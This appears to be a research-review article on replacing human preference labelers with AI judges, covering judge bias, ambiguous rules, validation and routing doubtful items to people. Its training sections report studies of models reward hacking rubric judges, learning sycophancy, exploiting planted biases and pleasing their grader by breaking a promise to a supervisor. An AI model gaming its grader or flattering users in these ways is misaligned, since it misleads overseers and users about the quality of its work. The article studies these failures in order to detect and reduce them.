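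All six judges were right on every pair with a clear winner and every pair with identical scores. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they still named a winner some of the time, from 9 percent for Mistral-Small-24B to 81 percent for GLM-4-9B. Across the six models, 577 of these choices stayed the same when the answers swapped places, and every one of them went to the answer that won on more criteria, even though the judges' instructions banned deciding by that rule.

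These models ran without reasoning. When Pan and colleagues turned reasoning on for three models, they found only 2 violations in 9,720 judgments. Reasoning can therefore make a judge follow a rule for deferring, but most rubrics don't contain one. The researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model, the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, without saying how to weigh the criteria against each other. Its own scores showed a conflict in all 400 cases, but it named a winner in 176 of them, and in 119 of those it never stated the assumption behind its choice.

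The preference label "A is better" looks the same whether A won on every criterion or only under weights that nobody chose. Asking the judge for an explanation is of limited help, because it can list the scores correctly and then name a winner without explaining how the scores led to that choice.

People also disagree about the individual criteria. In MultiPref, raters scored each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then gave an overall choice. Pan and colleagues predicted that choice from the scores, using only cases in which one answer was at least as good on all three criteria and better on one. Across 2,707 comparisons, the prediction was wrong 0.6 percent of the time when it used the rater's own scores and 28.8 percent of the time when it used the average scores of the other three raters. Raters' overall choices followed from their own scores, but they often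 disagreed about which answer was better on a given criterion, and a rule for weighing the criteria would not resolve that disagreement.

### Fifty-six rules and five judges

To measure how often judges disagree about individual rules, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the 2023 version of Claude's constitution. They had five open-weight models (two Qwen models, two Gemma models and Llama 3.3 70B) judge whether the assistant's responses in real conversations complied with each rule.

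Their measure of disagreement is Shannon entropy. For one rule and one conversation, it is

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. If all five judges agree, H is 0. If three find that the response complies and two find that it doesn't, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4:

H = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits

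If five judges split four to one, the entropy H is 0.72 bits. An even split, which five judges can't produce, would give 1 bit. Averaging H over many conversations gives a score for the rule.

On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. On two of those rules, the judges disagreed in more than 85 percent of conversations. One required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other required it to clearly recognize rights to equality and fair treatment.

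One dissenter out of five counts as a split, so a panel would split in half of all conversations if each judge independently departed from the usual verdict just 13 percent of the time. Ordinary mistakes could cause many of these splits. The two worst rules are harder to explain by ordinary mistakes, because to split 85 percent of the time, each judge would have to depart from the usual verdict in about a third of conversations. For comparison, five judges flipping coins would split in 94 percent.

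The researchers' changes to the rules probably added to the disagreement. Under the original rules, a judge chose which of two responses better supported some value, while the adapted versions require a single response to support it. Many ordinary conversations have nothing to do with humanity's benefit, so if a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, one judge may pass a harmless answer and another may fail it because it expresses no desire to benefit humanity. Comparing two spreadsheet answers would avoid that dispute, but the judge would have to choose between them using a rule that hardly applies. The percentages therefore don't show how often judges would disagree if they used these rules to compare answers. They also don't show whether people would have disagreed less, because no human panel applied the 56 rules.

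Newer judges have the same problem, even with a more detailed rulebook. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models check 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec.

The researchers found that Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent of the responses as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. Agreement among the three, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.42. Most disagreements came from different readings of the principles, not oversights. In one case, o3 found a violation because an educational answer about loan decisions had no disclaimer about financial advice. *Mind the Gap* (2026) summarizes a related finding from the same work, that where models' behavior diverges widely, the specification is likely to contain a contradiction or a gap.

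### How judges read rules, and what changes their readings

Judges may also read rules more broadly than the rules' authors intended. In a study by He and colleagues, five judges each gave verdicts under a narrow reading that stays close to the text, under a broad reading that follows the rule's purpose, and with no guidance. For conversations where the two readings gave opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which one matched the unguided verdict. All five judges leaned toward broad readings overall, but the lean varied by rule, and most read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly.

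For the credit card question, "financial advice" might mean only recommendations of particular investments, or it might mean anything that helps a user decide what to do with money. A judge that uses the broad meaning would fail many more answers. If the human labelers had used the narrow one, replacing them with this judge would change the company's policy even though the wording of the rule stayed the same.

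Telling all the judges to use the same interpretive strategy reduced disagreement. The researchers tested 12 strategies adapted from legal practice on the five rules that the judges disagreed about most. For each rule, disagreement, measured as entropy, was highest or nearly highest when the judges received no guidance. Many strategies helped with a rule about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

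They also had a small model rewrite rules to reduce disagreement. The table gives the average entropy on 5,000 conversations that the model did not use when rewriting the rules.

| Original rule (shortened) | Revised rule (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and reputation | Do not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
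| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The drop is large, but all the verdicts came from one Qwen model, following each of the 12 interpretive strategies in turn, rather than from the five-judge panel. Low entropy therefore means that the model reached the same verdict however it was told to read the rule. The rules tested were also not the five that had divided the panel most, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewriting would make different models agree on the hardest rules.

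Three of the rewrites turned a duty into a prohibition. An answer about spreadsheets does nothing to oppose torture, but it doesn't promote torture either, so it clearly passes the new rule. The change makes the rule easier to apply, but it also requires less of the assistant, so an answer that describes slavery neutrally might fail the original and pass the revision. He et al. had seven people check the rewrites, and most of them saw no substantial change in meaning in the versions in the table. Still, entropy can't distinguish a clear rule from an empty one, because a rule that every response passes has an entropy of 0 but is useless for choosing between two answers.

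### Whether the judges should agree

He et al. treat differences between judges mainly as inconsistency to reduce. If judges read a rule differently, the assistant's training depends on which model was the judge. The researchers compare rewriting a rule to an agency clarifying a vague law, and telling judges how to read it to the conventions that limit a court's discretion. They accept that open-ended wording is sometimes useful, but consider it risky in AI training, which has no courts of appeal to correct a bad reading.

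Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, reply that many of these differences arise because judges choose different defensible readings of a rule. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and reasonable people disagree about which should count. When a model picks one reading and presents the result as a plain application of the rule, it skips the discussion people would normally have to settle the rule's meaning. They call this ambiguity collapse. In their view, agreement among all five judges would not solve the problem and might make it worse, because a disputable choice would look like the only correct answer.

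They argue that defining the terms helps only partly. Even if a definition establishes that "harmful" includes emotional harm, somebody still has to decide whether a borderline message is upsetting enough to count.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the splits in more than 85 percent of conversations as a sign that people can reasonably disagree about what benefits humanity. That figure is weak support for their argument, since many of the splits may be about whether the rule applies to a spreadsheet question at all. But their main point, that judges can share a reading of a rule just as they share mistakes, doesn't depend on the figure.

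Another argument for open wording is that it lets people with different aims support the same rule. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in four public consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. More ambiguous proposals did not win more support across opposing groups. In a separate British experiment, people were less likely to agree strongly with ambiguous statements, and ambiguity did not win over opponents. The ambiguity scores came from simulated raters, so the evidence is indirect, but it gives developers little reason to keep a rule vague for the sake of consensus.

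A developer who needs one label per pair can't leave every reading open. If half the judge's verdicts follow a narrow reading of "financial advice" and half a broad one, the labels contradict each other and don't record a single policy. The objection of Gur-Arieh and colleagues applies more strongly to who chooses the reading than to the choice itself. If a policy lead writes into the rule that general information about interest rates is allowed and gives a reason, others can challenge that decision. A model searching for wording that maximizes agreement can make an equally important decision that nobody reviews. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their method doesn't guarantee that a rewritten rule matches its author's intent.

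### Finding unclear rules faster with AI judges

AI judges can also expose unclear rules sooner than human labelers would. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a procedure for writing content policies. Policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same examples from the written policy without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguous definitions, and revise the policy. They repeat this until they are satisfied. OpenAI estimates that this shortens the cycle from months to hours.

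A model is useful here partly because it lacks the experts' background knowledge. Colleagues who have discussed a policy for months may all know what "graphic" means and never notice that the text doesn't define it. A model working from the text will sometimes apply another meaning, and the experts can then see that the definition is missing.

Another method needs no expert labels at first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a moderation system that has a model judge each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. For the credit card question, one version might ban "financial advice" and another "guidance on personal finances". Different verdicts would suggest that the outcome depends on wording the policy's authors had not thought about.

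Models are less reliable at writing the correction. In the disease-marking study, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marks with the approved ones using an F1 score, which combines the share of its marks that were right with the share of approved marks it found. The score was 0.36 with a simple prompt and 0.46 with the original guidelines. It rose to 0.50 when GPT-4o analyzed its errors on a few documents and revised the guidelines, and to 0.58 when a human expert revised them using GPT-4o's error report.

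Some of the revisions lowered scores for particular kinds of phrases, which the overall score doesn't show. For phrases that name several diseases at once, the score was 0.42 with the original guidelines, 0.24 after the model's revision and 0.07 after the expert's. For disease names that modify another noun, the corresponding scores were 0.22, 0.12 and 0.51. A team should therefore retest the other rules every time it changes a written rule.

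Kim, Kim and Aizawa built a more careful version of this process. A model labels ten documents that already have approved answers, and software finds the most common type of error. The model then explains the error, turns the explanation into a general rule with exceptions, and adds the rule to the guidelines. It also receives examples it already handles correctly, with instructions not to change their results. The system discards any revision that doesn't help. The researchers found that this process improved labeling in tests with GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models, though they still saw much room for improvement.

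These projects all had approved answers, and the model's task was to find wording that reproduced them. This approach suits a case like "tumor", where the annotators had already made a decision and the guidelines failed to convey it. It doesn't help when nobody has decided whether a remark about credit card interest counts as advice. The model can show that the rule leaves the question open and draft wording for either answer, but someone with the authority to choose has to decide the approved label.

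### What the human labelers provided

Replacing labelers could remove the ability to notice an unclear rule, the permission to report it, or a person who has to respond, and the evidence differs for each.

AI judges seem less able than human labelers to notice that a rule is unclear, at least when they work alone. Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university speech policies, from vague to precise, and had 30 Americans apply each one to 20 real campus controversies. They scored disagreement on each case as 4x(1 − x), where x is the share of verdicts that permit the speech, so the score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 for an even split. They then asked a language model to rate how ambiguous each policy was. Its ratings correlated only weakly with the disagreement among people, even when the prompt told it to imagine how people might apply the policy.

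Simulating the disagreement worked better. When a model judged each case from the points of view of 30 different people, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human scores. This correlation is moderate and comes from only 20 policies, but it suggests that a developer will learn more by having a model apply a rule to difficult cases from several viewpoints than by asking whether the rule is clear.

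A judge can also miss a conflict that people see. Pan and colleagues selected 23 MultiPref pairs on which all four raters agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness favored different responses. They told GPT-6.1-sol to defer whenever the criteria conflicted, but it still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. Its own scores showed no conflict in any of those 16 cases, so it had not broken the instruction. We don't know how often ordinary labelers miss such conflicts, so we can't yet say that the judge introduced this failure.

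Permission to defer is easier to restore. GPT-6.1-sol had named a winner in 176 of 400 artificial conflicts, but it named none once the instructions told it when to defer. It also got all 400 control cases right, so it had not simply stopped deciding. Pan and colleagues changed the output format along with the instruction, and either change may have helped. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, similarly lets its judges return "CANNOT_ASSESS" and requires them to give a reason for every verdict.

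In that framework, the developer chooses in advance how the software treats a criterion that the judge couldn't assess: skip it, score it as zero, give partial credit or count it as a failure. Grading continues under every setting, whether or not anyone reads the reason. This points to the largest loss, which is access to someone who can clarify or revise the rule. When an InstructGPT labeler asked a question in the chat room, a researcher was there to answer it, and the answer could change the instructions for everyone. OpenAI's moderation procedure kept people in this role, and its policy experts examine each mismatch and revise the text. In Constitutional AI, the judge could choose only (A) or (B), and the published procedure had no step for returning a doubtful pair to the people who wrote the principles.

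A team can quickly add a "rule unclear" option to the judge's prompt, but the judge will keep labeling pairs under the same unclear wording unless someone has the job of answering the judge's reports and the authority to change the rule.

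## What happens to a model trained on the judge's labels

Two AI judges can be equally accurate and still train very different assistants. Suppose each judge's score correlates at 0.95 with an answer's quality. One judge's errors are random, while the other's come almost entirely from length, which correlates at 0.3 with its score and not at all with quality. If all these measures follow a bell curve, both judges pick the better of two random answers about 90 percent of the time.

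As a simple stand-in for training, suppose the assistant writes 16 answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-16. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With either judge, quality rises by 0.95 × 1.77, or about 1.7 standard deviations. The judge with random errors changes nothing else, but the other judge also raises length by 0.3 × 1.77, or about 0.5 standard deviations. With that judge, picking the best of 1,000 answers would raise length by about 1.0 standard deviation.

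An agreement test might not have revealed a problem, because a judge like this picks the longer answer in about 60 percent of pairs, roughly as often as people did in *PRIMEAPE*.

If one in ten of the judge's labels is wrong at random, an answer that should win 80 percent of its comparisons wins 74 percent. A reward model trained on these labels learns smaller gaps between answers but, with enough data, ranks them in the same order. If the wrong labels all favor longer answers, the model learns to score answers higher for being longer.

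Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Let U be the share of the model's possible answers that score no higher than a given one. Picking the best of N answers changes the average level of any trait g by

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

The trait grows if it is more common among the top-scoring answers than among the rest, and shrinks if it is less common. If the model never shows the trait, the covariance is zero and selection can't produce it.

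They tested this on prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The answers that went along with the mistake scored higher on average for 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Choosing from more answers made the model agree with the user more often on those prompts, while it made the model correct the user more often on the rest.

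### Errors that a model can exploit

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automated rewards, many of them on mathematics and programming. Random errors mostly slowed training. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30 percent of questions.

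Errors that depend on a feature of the answer can do far more damage. When a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", the trained model solved 0.6 percent of problems, compared with 85.6 percent with a correct checker. In another experiment, phrases that usually introduce reasoning could fool an AI judge, and 94 percent of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

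This distinction affects which of the biases in earlier sections matter most for training. An assistant can make its answers longer, more flattering or more heavily formatted, but it can't control whether its answer is shown first. So if the developer randomizes or reverses the order of the answers, position bias can still make some labels wrong, but it gives the assistant nothing to exploit.

### The same model trained on human and AI labels

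In the classic comparison, Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a small PaLM 2 model using human labels and another using labels from a much larger PaLM 2 judge. People then compared each copy's answers with those the small model gave before reinforcement learning.

| Result | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the baseline | 71% | 73% |
| Summaries, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
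| Helpfulness: wins against the baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Helpfulness, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless answers (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Harmless answers, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

Models trained on AI labels and models trained on human labels did about equally well on summaries and helpfulness, and direct comparisons between the two were also close to even. The models trained on AI labels did better on harmlessness, and the difference was statistically significant. But raters only marked each answer as harmless or harmful, so a useless refusal would count as a success.

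Length was the only bias Lee and colleagues measured after training. Summaries averaged 132 characters for the baseline, 161 after training on human labels and 164 after training on AI labels. Adjusting for length removed more than half of each model's lead over the baseline. By this measure, the judge inherited the labelers' preference for length and barely amplified it. But the study used short summaries and a 2023 judge, and some of the extra length may have been useful.

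The people who scored the models had biases of their own. If the labelers, the judge and the raters all like confident wording, training will make the assistant sound more confident and the raters will record an improvement. Other steps may have kept problems out of the ratings. Both trained models often added stray periods or spaces to the end of summaries, possibly because this raised their reward, and the researchers removed these before the raters saw the summaries. They also chose the final version of each model from four candidates, partly by asking an AI judge and partly by reading a dozen examples.

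The model trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences, and several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?", a question the post hadn't asked. The model trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the author's age. When people rated 70 examples without knowing which model wrote them, the scores for accuracy, coverage and coherence did not differ significantly, though a sample that small could miss a moderate difference.

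The experiment also shows how little an accuracy figure can reveal about the trained assistant. On summaries, the reward model trained on human labels predicted new human labels 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.2 percent for the one trained on AI labels, but the resulting assistants were about equally good. Lee and colleagues also compared AI labels from two prompts. A simple prompt produced a reward model with 77.9 percent accuracy, while a detailed prompt with reasoning produced the one with 74.2 percent. People nevertheless preferred the summaries from the second model's training 59 percent of the time. (The second prompt's labels had agreed with people slightly more often, so the accuracy of the labels and that of the reward model gave opposite predictions.)

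Even the smallest PaLM 2 judge was useful, despite its low agreement with people and strong position bias. A model trained on its labels beat the baseline 68 percent of the time, not significantly less than the 71 percent for the large judge. Averaging the judge's preferences over both orders of the responses probably turned most of its position bias into labels near 0.5, which gave the reward model little information but didn't mislead it.

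Combining human and AI labels did not help. A model trained on both beat the baseline 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for human labels alone in the same experiment, a difference that could be due to chance. But how the labels are combined may matter. *RLTHF* (2025) used human labels for a selected 6 to 7 percent of the data and AI labels for the rest. The resulting models had higher win rates than models trained entirely on human labels, while using the same number of randomly chosen human labels worked less well. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) found that correcting for the judge's bias worked better than pooling the two kinds of labels.

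### Letting the judge score answers during training

A reward model learns from answers the assistant wrote before training. As the assistant changes, the reward model has to score answers unlike any it has seen. Lee and colleagues avoided this by having the smallest PaLM 2 judge rate each new answer directly. The resulting summaries beat the baseline 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent when they used the same judge's labels to train a reward model. On helpfulness, direct scoring won 66 percent of the time, even though the judge was the same model as the assistant before this training.

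With direct scoring, the assistant can also learn the judge's weaknesses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied models trained against a judge that had no correct answers to consult. The training produced substantive errors optimized to convince the judge, and telling the judge to work out the answer itself did not eliminate them. Lee and colleagues' test might have missed such errors, because its raters chose the answer they preferred and also had no correct answers to consult.

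The risk is greater when a model judges itself. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that, at the same overall error rate, reward errors that depended on the model in training did substantially more harm than errors that didn't. Wrongly rewarding bad answers also did much more damage than wrongly rejecting good ones, so a model that judges its own mistakes leniently makes errors that are harmful in both ways.

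### Training against a rubric

Many developers now have a judge check each answer against a list of criteria and use the total as the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied and counted how many a panel of three more capable models unanimously rejected.

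With the weak judge, the share of new credit that was undeserved rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. The medical model trained with the weak judge also began to decline on HealthBench, losing a quarter of its gain between steps 200 and 450. Its training reward kept rising, so a developer watching only that number would have seen no reason to stop training.

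The judges often gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion requires a drug's dose and its side effects, an answer that gives only the dose might pass. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

A better judge could not make up for an incomplete rubric. The three panel models compared the original model's answers with its answers after medical training that used the stronger judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight was for including something, and less than 9 percent was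 for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

People who applied that rubric faithfully would have rewarded the same answers, so this failure comes from the rubric and not from replacing labelers. People might have complained that the rubric favored bloated answers, but the experiment used no human labelers. Its reference verdicts also came from AI models, which may share some of the training judges' mistakes.

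One remedy that takes little extra compute is to keep changing which criteria count toward the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random set of criteria at each training step. Removing 30 to 50 percent of them worked best, and the method raised the scores a stronger judge gave the model by up to 3 percent on a hard version of HealthBench and 7 percent on a set of research questions.

A rubric's wording can also lead an assistant to flatter users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor agreement. Claude Opus wrote the rubrics, and the one for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model to follow it and another to follow its opposite.

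After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the values agreed inappropriately with users 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained on the opposites and 37.9 percent for one trained with a neutral judge. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. Because all the models started out identical, any difference in what they learned would have produced a growing gap. The result therefore shows that judges can pass on a preference for agreement, but it doesn't show that training exaggerated that preference. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

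A model doesn't always learn to exploit a judge's bias. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge one of four biases: a bonus for certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular format. They trained a model on each bias with two datasets. The model learned to exploit the bonuses for words and self-praise on both datasets, but those for blessings and format on only one each. In the two cases where it didn't learn, the model may have produced the rewarded behavior too rarely, which fits Shapira and colleagues' result.

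The model began exploiting a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was more common in good answers. On an instruction-following dataset, the rewarded words were slightly more common in successful answers, and the model began exploiting them at around step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and the model began exploiting it at around step 478. A short trial run could therefore miss a bias that appears later. Self-praise also did more damage in the end, lowering the model's HealthBench score to 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training without the added bias.

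### Learning to please the grader

Besides learning to write longer or more flattering answers, a model could learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research. They used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

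A model whose goal is to please its grader usually behaves like one whose goal is to help. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles. One copy of each learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another learned the reverse. The researchers then gave the copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

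The late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent after learning that the grader rewards honesty. The early version did so 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. The late version also followed the grader's preferences more often than the early version on harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, the models' choices changed comparatively little over training.

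This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, but not that AI judges cause the problem. The grader in the documents was an automated program for scoring code, not a language model applying written rules, and the researchers limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. Their definition of a grader also includes reward models, so training on human labels could have the same effect. There is reason to expect more grader-pleasing with AI judges, because an AI judge may be easier to anticipate than a varied group of people, especially if it is related to the assistant. However, the experiment did not compare AI judges with human labelers.

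### Which biases have grown in training

The table separates effects that researchers have observed in trained models from those that the judges' measured biases only lead us to expect.

| Tendency in the trained model | Status with AI judges | Comparison with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | Observed | Nearly the same growth on summaries |
| Satisfying the judge without meeting the criterion | Observed, growing with a weak judge | None |
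| Inappropriate agreement | Observed with selected rubrics | None under the same rules |
| Self-praise and favored words | Observed when researchers planted the bias | None |
| Siding with the grader | Observed with an automated code grader | None |
| Heavier formatting | Expected | None |
| Imitating the judge's own style | Expected | None |
| Following the judge's reading of an unclear rule | Expected | None |

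The three expected effects are plausible because the assistant can control all of them. For example, if a judge always interprets "financial advice" broadly, an assistant trained on its labels should learn to avoid more questions about money. But Wang and colleagues' failed cases are a reason not to assume that every measured bias will grow.

Some effects may be impossible to predict from the labels. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that biased judges could pass behavioral traits to a neutral model through preference labels alone. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the same problem when the judge gives scores instead. In its main experiment, a judge with a favorite animal scored lists of invented words or numbers, and the researchers measured whether the model trained on those scores shifted its preference toward that animal. Tests for length or tone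 would not detect such a trait, because the lists never mention animals.

A developer can fill some of the gaps in the table by training two copies of a small model on the same answer pairs, one with human labels and one with the judge's. Both sets of labels should follow the same written rules. The developer can then compare each copy's answers before and after training for length, formatting, agreement with false claims and factual errors, using programs and known answers where possible. If formatting rises by 10 percent in one copy and 40 percent in the other, the labels are the likely cause of the difference, although repeating the training with different random seeds would help rule out chance.

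Measuring several traits at once is important, even when only one is a concern. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias redirects training toward others, so a developer who removes the reward for length could get an assistant that writes shorter answers but flatters more.

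## Deciding which labels and rule questions stay with people

An AI judge can take over most of the labeling while people test it before it starts, label the items it is likely to get wrong, check a regular sample of its other labels, and decide what the rules mean. In 2026, Netflix and the education software company MagicSchool both published accounts of how they divided this work. Both had far more AI verdicts than people could read, though neither was producing training labels.

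### Testing the judge before it labels anything

Norman and colleagues turned their audit of 21 judges into a five-step validation protocol:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha alongside raw agreement, and treat the chance-corrected figure as the main result.
2. Judge each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Measure repeatability over at least three runs at temperature 0, with caching off.
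4. Test on at least two benchmarks, one whose labels record preferences and one whose labels record correct answers.
5. If repeatability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10.

A developer can run all of this on public benchmarks without collecting any new labels. The fourth step would expose a judge like Llama 3.3 70B, which predicted preferences well but often chose the wrong answer on JudgeBench. Only the fifth step has a pass mark, though, and it applies only to highly repeatable judges. If a judge has a repeatability of 0.90 and a position bias of 0.15, the developer reports both figures and the protocol gives no reason to reject it. Teams need to set their own limits, preferably before they see the results. (For agreement, the alternative annotator test supplies one.)

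The protocol does not test for self-preference or unclear rules. A judge like GPT-5 could do well on every step and still pass its own broken programs far more often than those of other models. At temperature 0, a judge may also interpret an unclear term like "financial advice" in the same debatable way every time, which the third step would record as good repeatability.

Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google's October 2026 guidance advises teams to score the same output several times and to treat large swings in the scores as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous. Repeated scoring will miss any unclear rule that the judge reads the same way each time. Rewording the rule and checking whether the verdict changes is a more direct test.

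Public benchmarks also use their own labeling rules, so a team needs some labels made under the rules it will use. Google's developer guide *Build an expert judge* calls 30 labels from a domain expert "infinitely better" than 300 from non-experts. Experts may well avoid mistakes that other labelers share. But if the judge agrees with 80 percent of 30 labels, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so 30 labels are enough to reject a terrible judge but not to choose between two decent ones.

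Teams should break down the results by rule, because some rules may have to stay with people entirely. For example, if a team's judges did as badly on flattery as the ones Huang and colleagues tested, the team could assign every flattery label to people.

Assigning work by category requires information that is available before anyone labels the item, such as the rule or the type of request. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, used a small labeled sample to determine which AI judges were worth calling for each kind of item. On LLMBar, this method reached 73.3 percent accuracy with about 3.5 calls per item, compared with 66.9 percent when all seven judges were called for every item. On a set of Chatbot Arena pairs, the best plan was to call only one judge.

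Validation results also go out of date when a judge's model changes. At MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded the model behind one judge, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97 to 11 percent in a day. Staff had to investigate before they could confirm that the drop came from the judge rather than the product. A team should keep the model version fixed where the provider allows it and repeat the validation tests whenever the version changes.

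### Sending doubtful items to people

Within the categories the judge handles, a team can send an item to people when the verdict changes with the order of the answers, when judges on a panel disagree, or when the judge's output indicates that the rule doesn't decide the case.

JudgeBench includes correct answers, so we can estimate how many errors the flip trigger would find. As with Qwen earlier, about half of a judge's single verdicts on flipped pairs should be wrong. The table applies that share to the error and flip rates Norman and colleagues measured, per 1,000 pairs.

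| Judge | Errors | Pairs sent to people | Errors among those pairs | Errors nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 355 | 367 | 184 | 171 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 336 | 253 | 127 | 209 |
| GPT-5.4 | 188 | 105 | 53 | 135 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 132 | 156 | 78 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44 | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 20 | 10 | 26 |

Reviewers' time is well spent on these pairs, since about half of them contain an error. But for three of the four most accurate judges in the table, the trigger misses roughly three quarters of the errors, because those judges are usually wrong in both orders. (JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the figures for the two strongest judges come from a handful of flips.)

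A flip trigger also can't make up for a weak judge without passing on most of the items. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested fast models that return probabilities without written reasoning, and passed their uncertain items to a stronger AI judge. With the small model Kev-4B, it passed on every item whose verdict flipped. This beat passing on random items by 1.5 to 5 points, but Kev-4B had to pass on 80 percent of LLMBar items to come within a point of the stronger judge. A better first model, Jev, came equally close after passing on only 10 percent.

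Looking for disagreement among judges also misses some errors. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tested 17 judges on Chatbot Arena in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* and found that the majority verdict differed from the user's vote on 34.3 percent of items. On the half where the judges agreed most, it still differed on 25.2 percent. The researchers then built a risk score that also uses the judges' probabilities and their sensitivity to changes in the prompt, such as swapping the answers. On the half that this score rated safest, the majority verdict differed from the user's vote on 19.5 percent. In one case, every judge chose answer A while the user chose B, and the only warning sign was the judges' unusual sensitivity to answer order. The score needs token probabilities, which many providers don't supply.

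A second AI judge is a poor substitute for a person on these items. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that three ordinary AI judges repeated Jev's most confident mistakes 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain items to one of those judges mainly saved money, and it improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the cutoff with hindsight.

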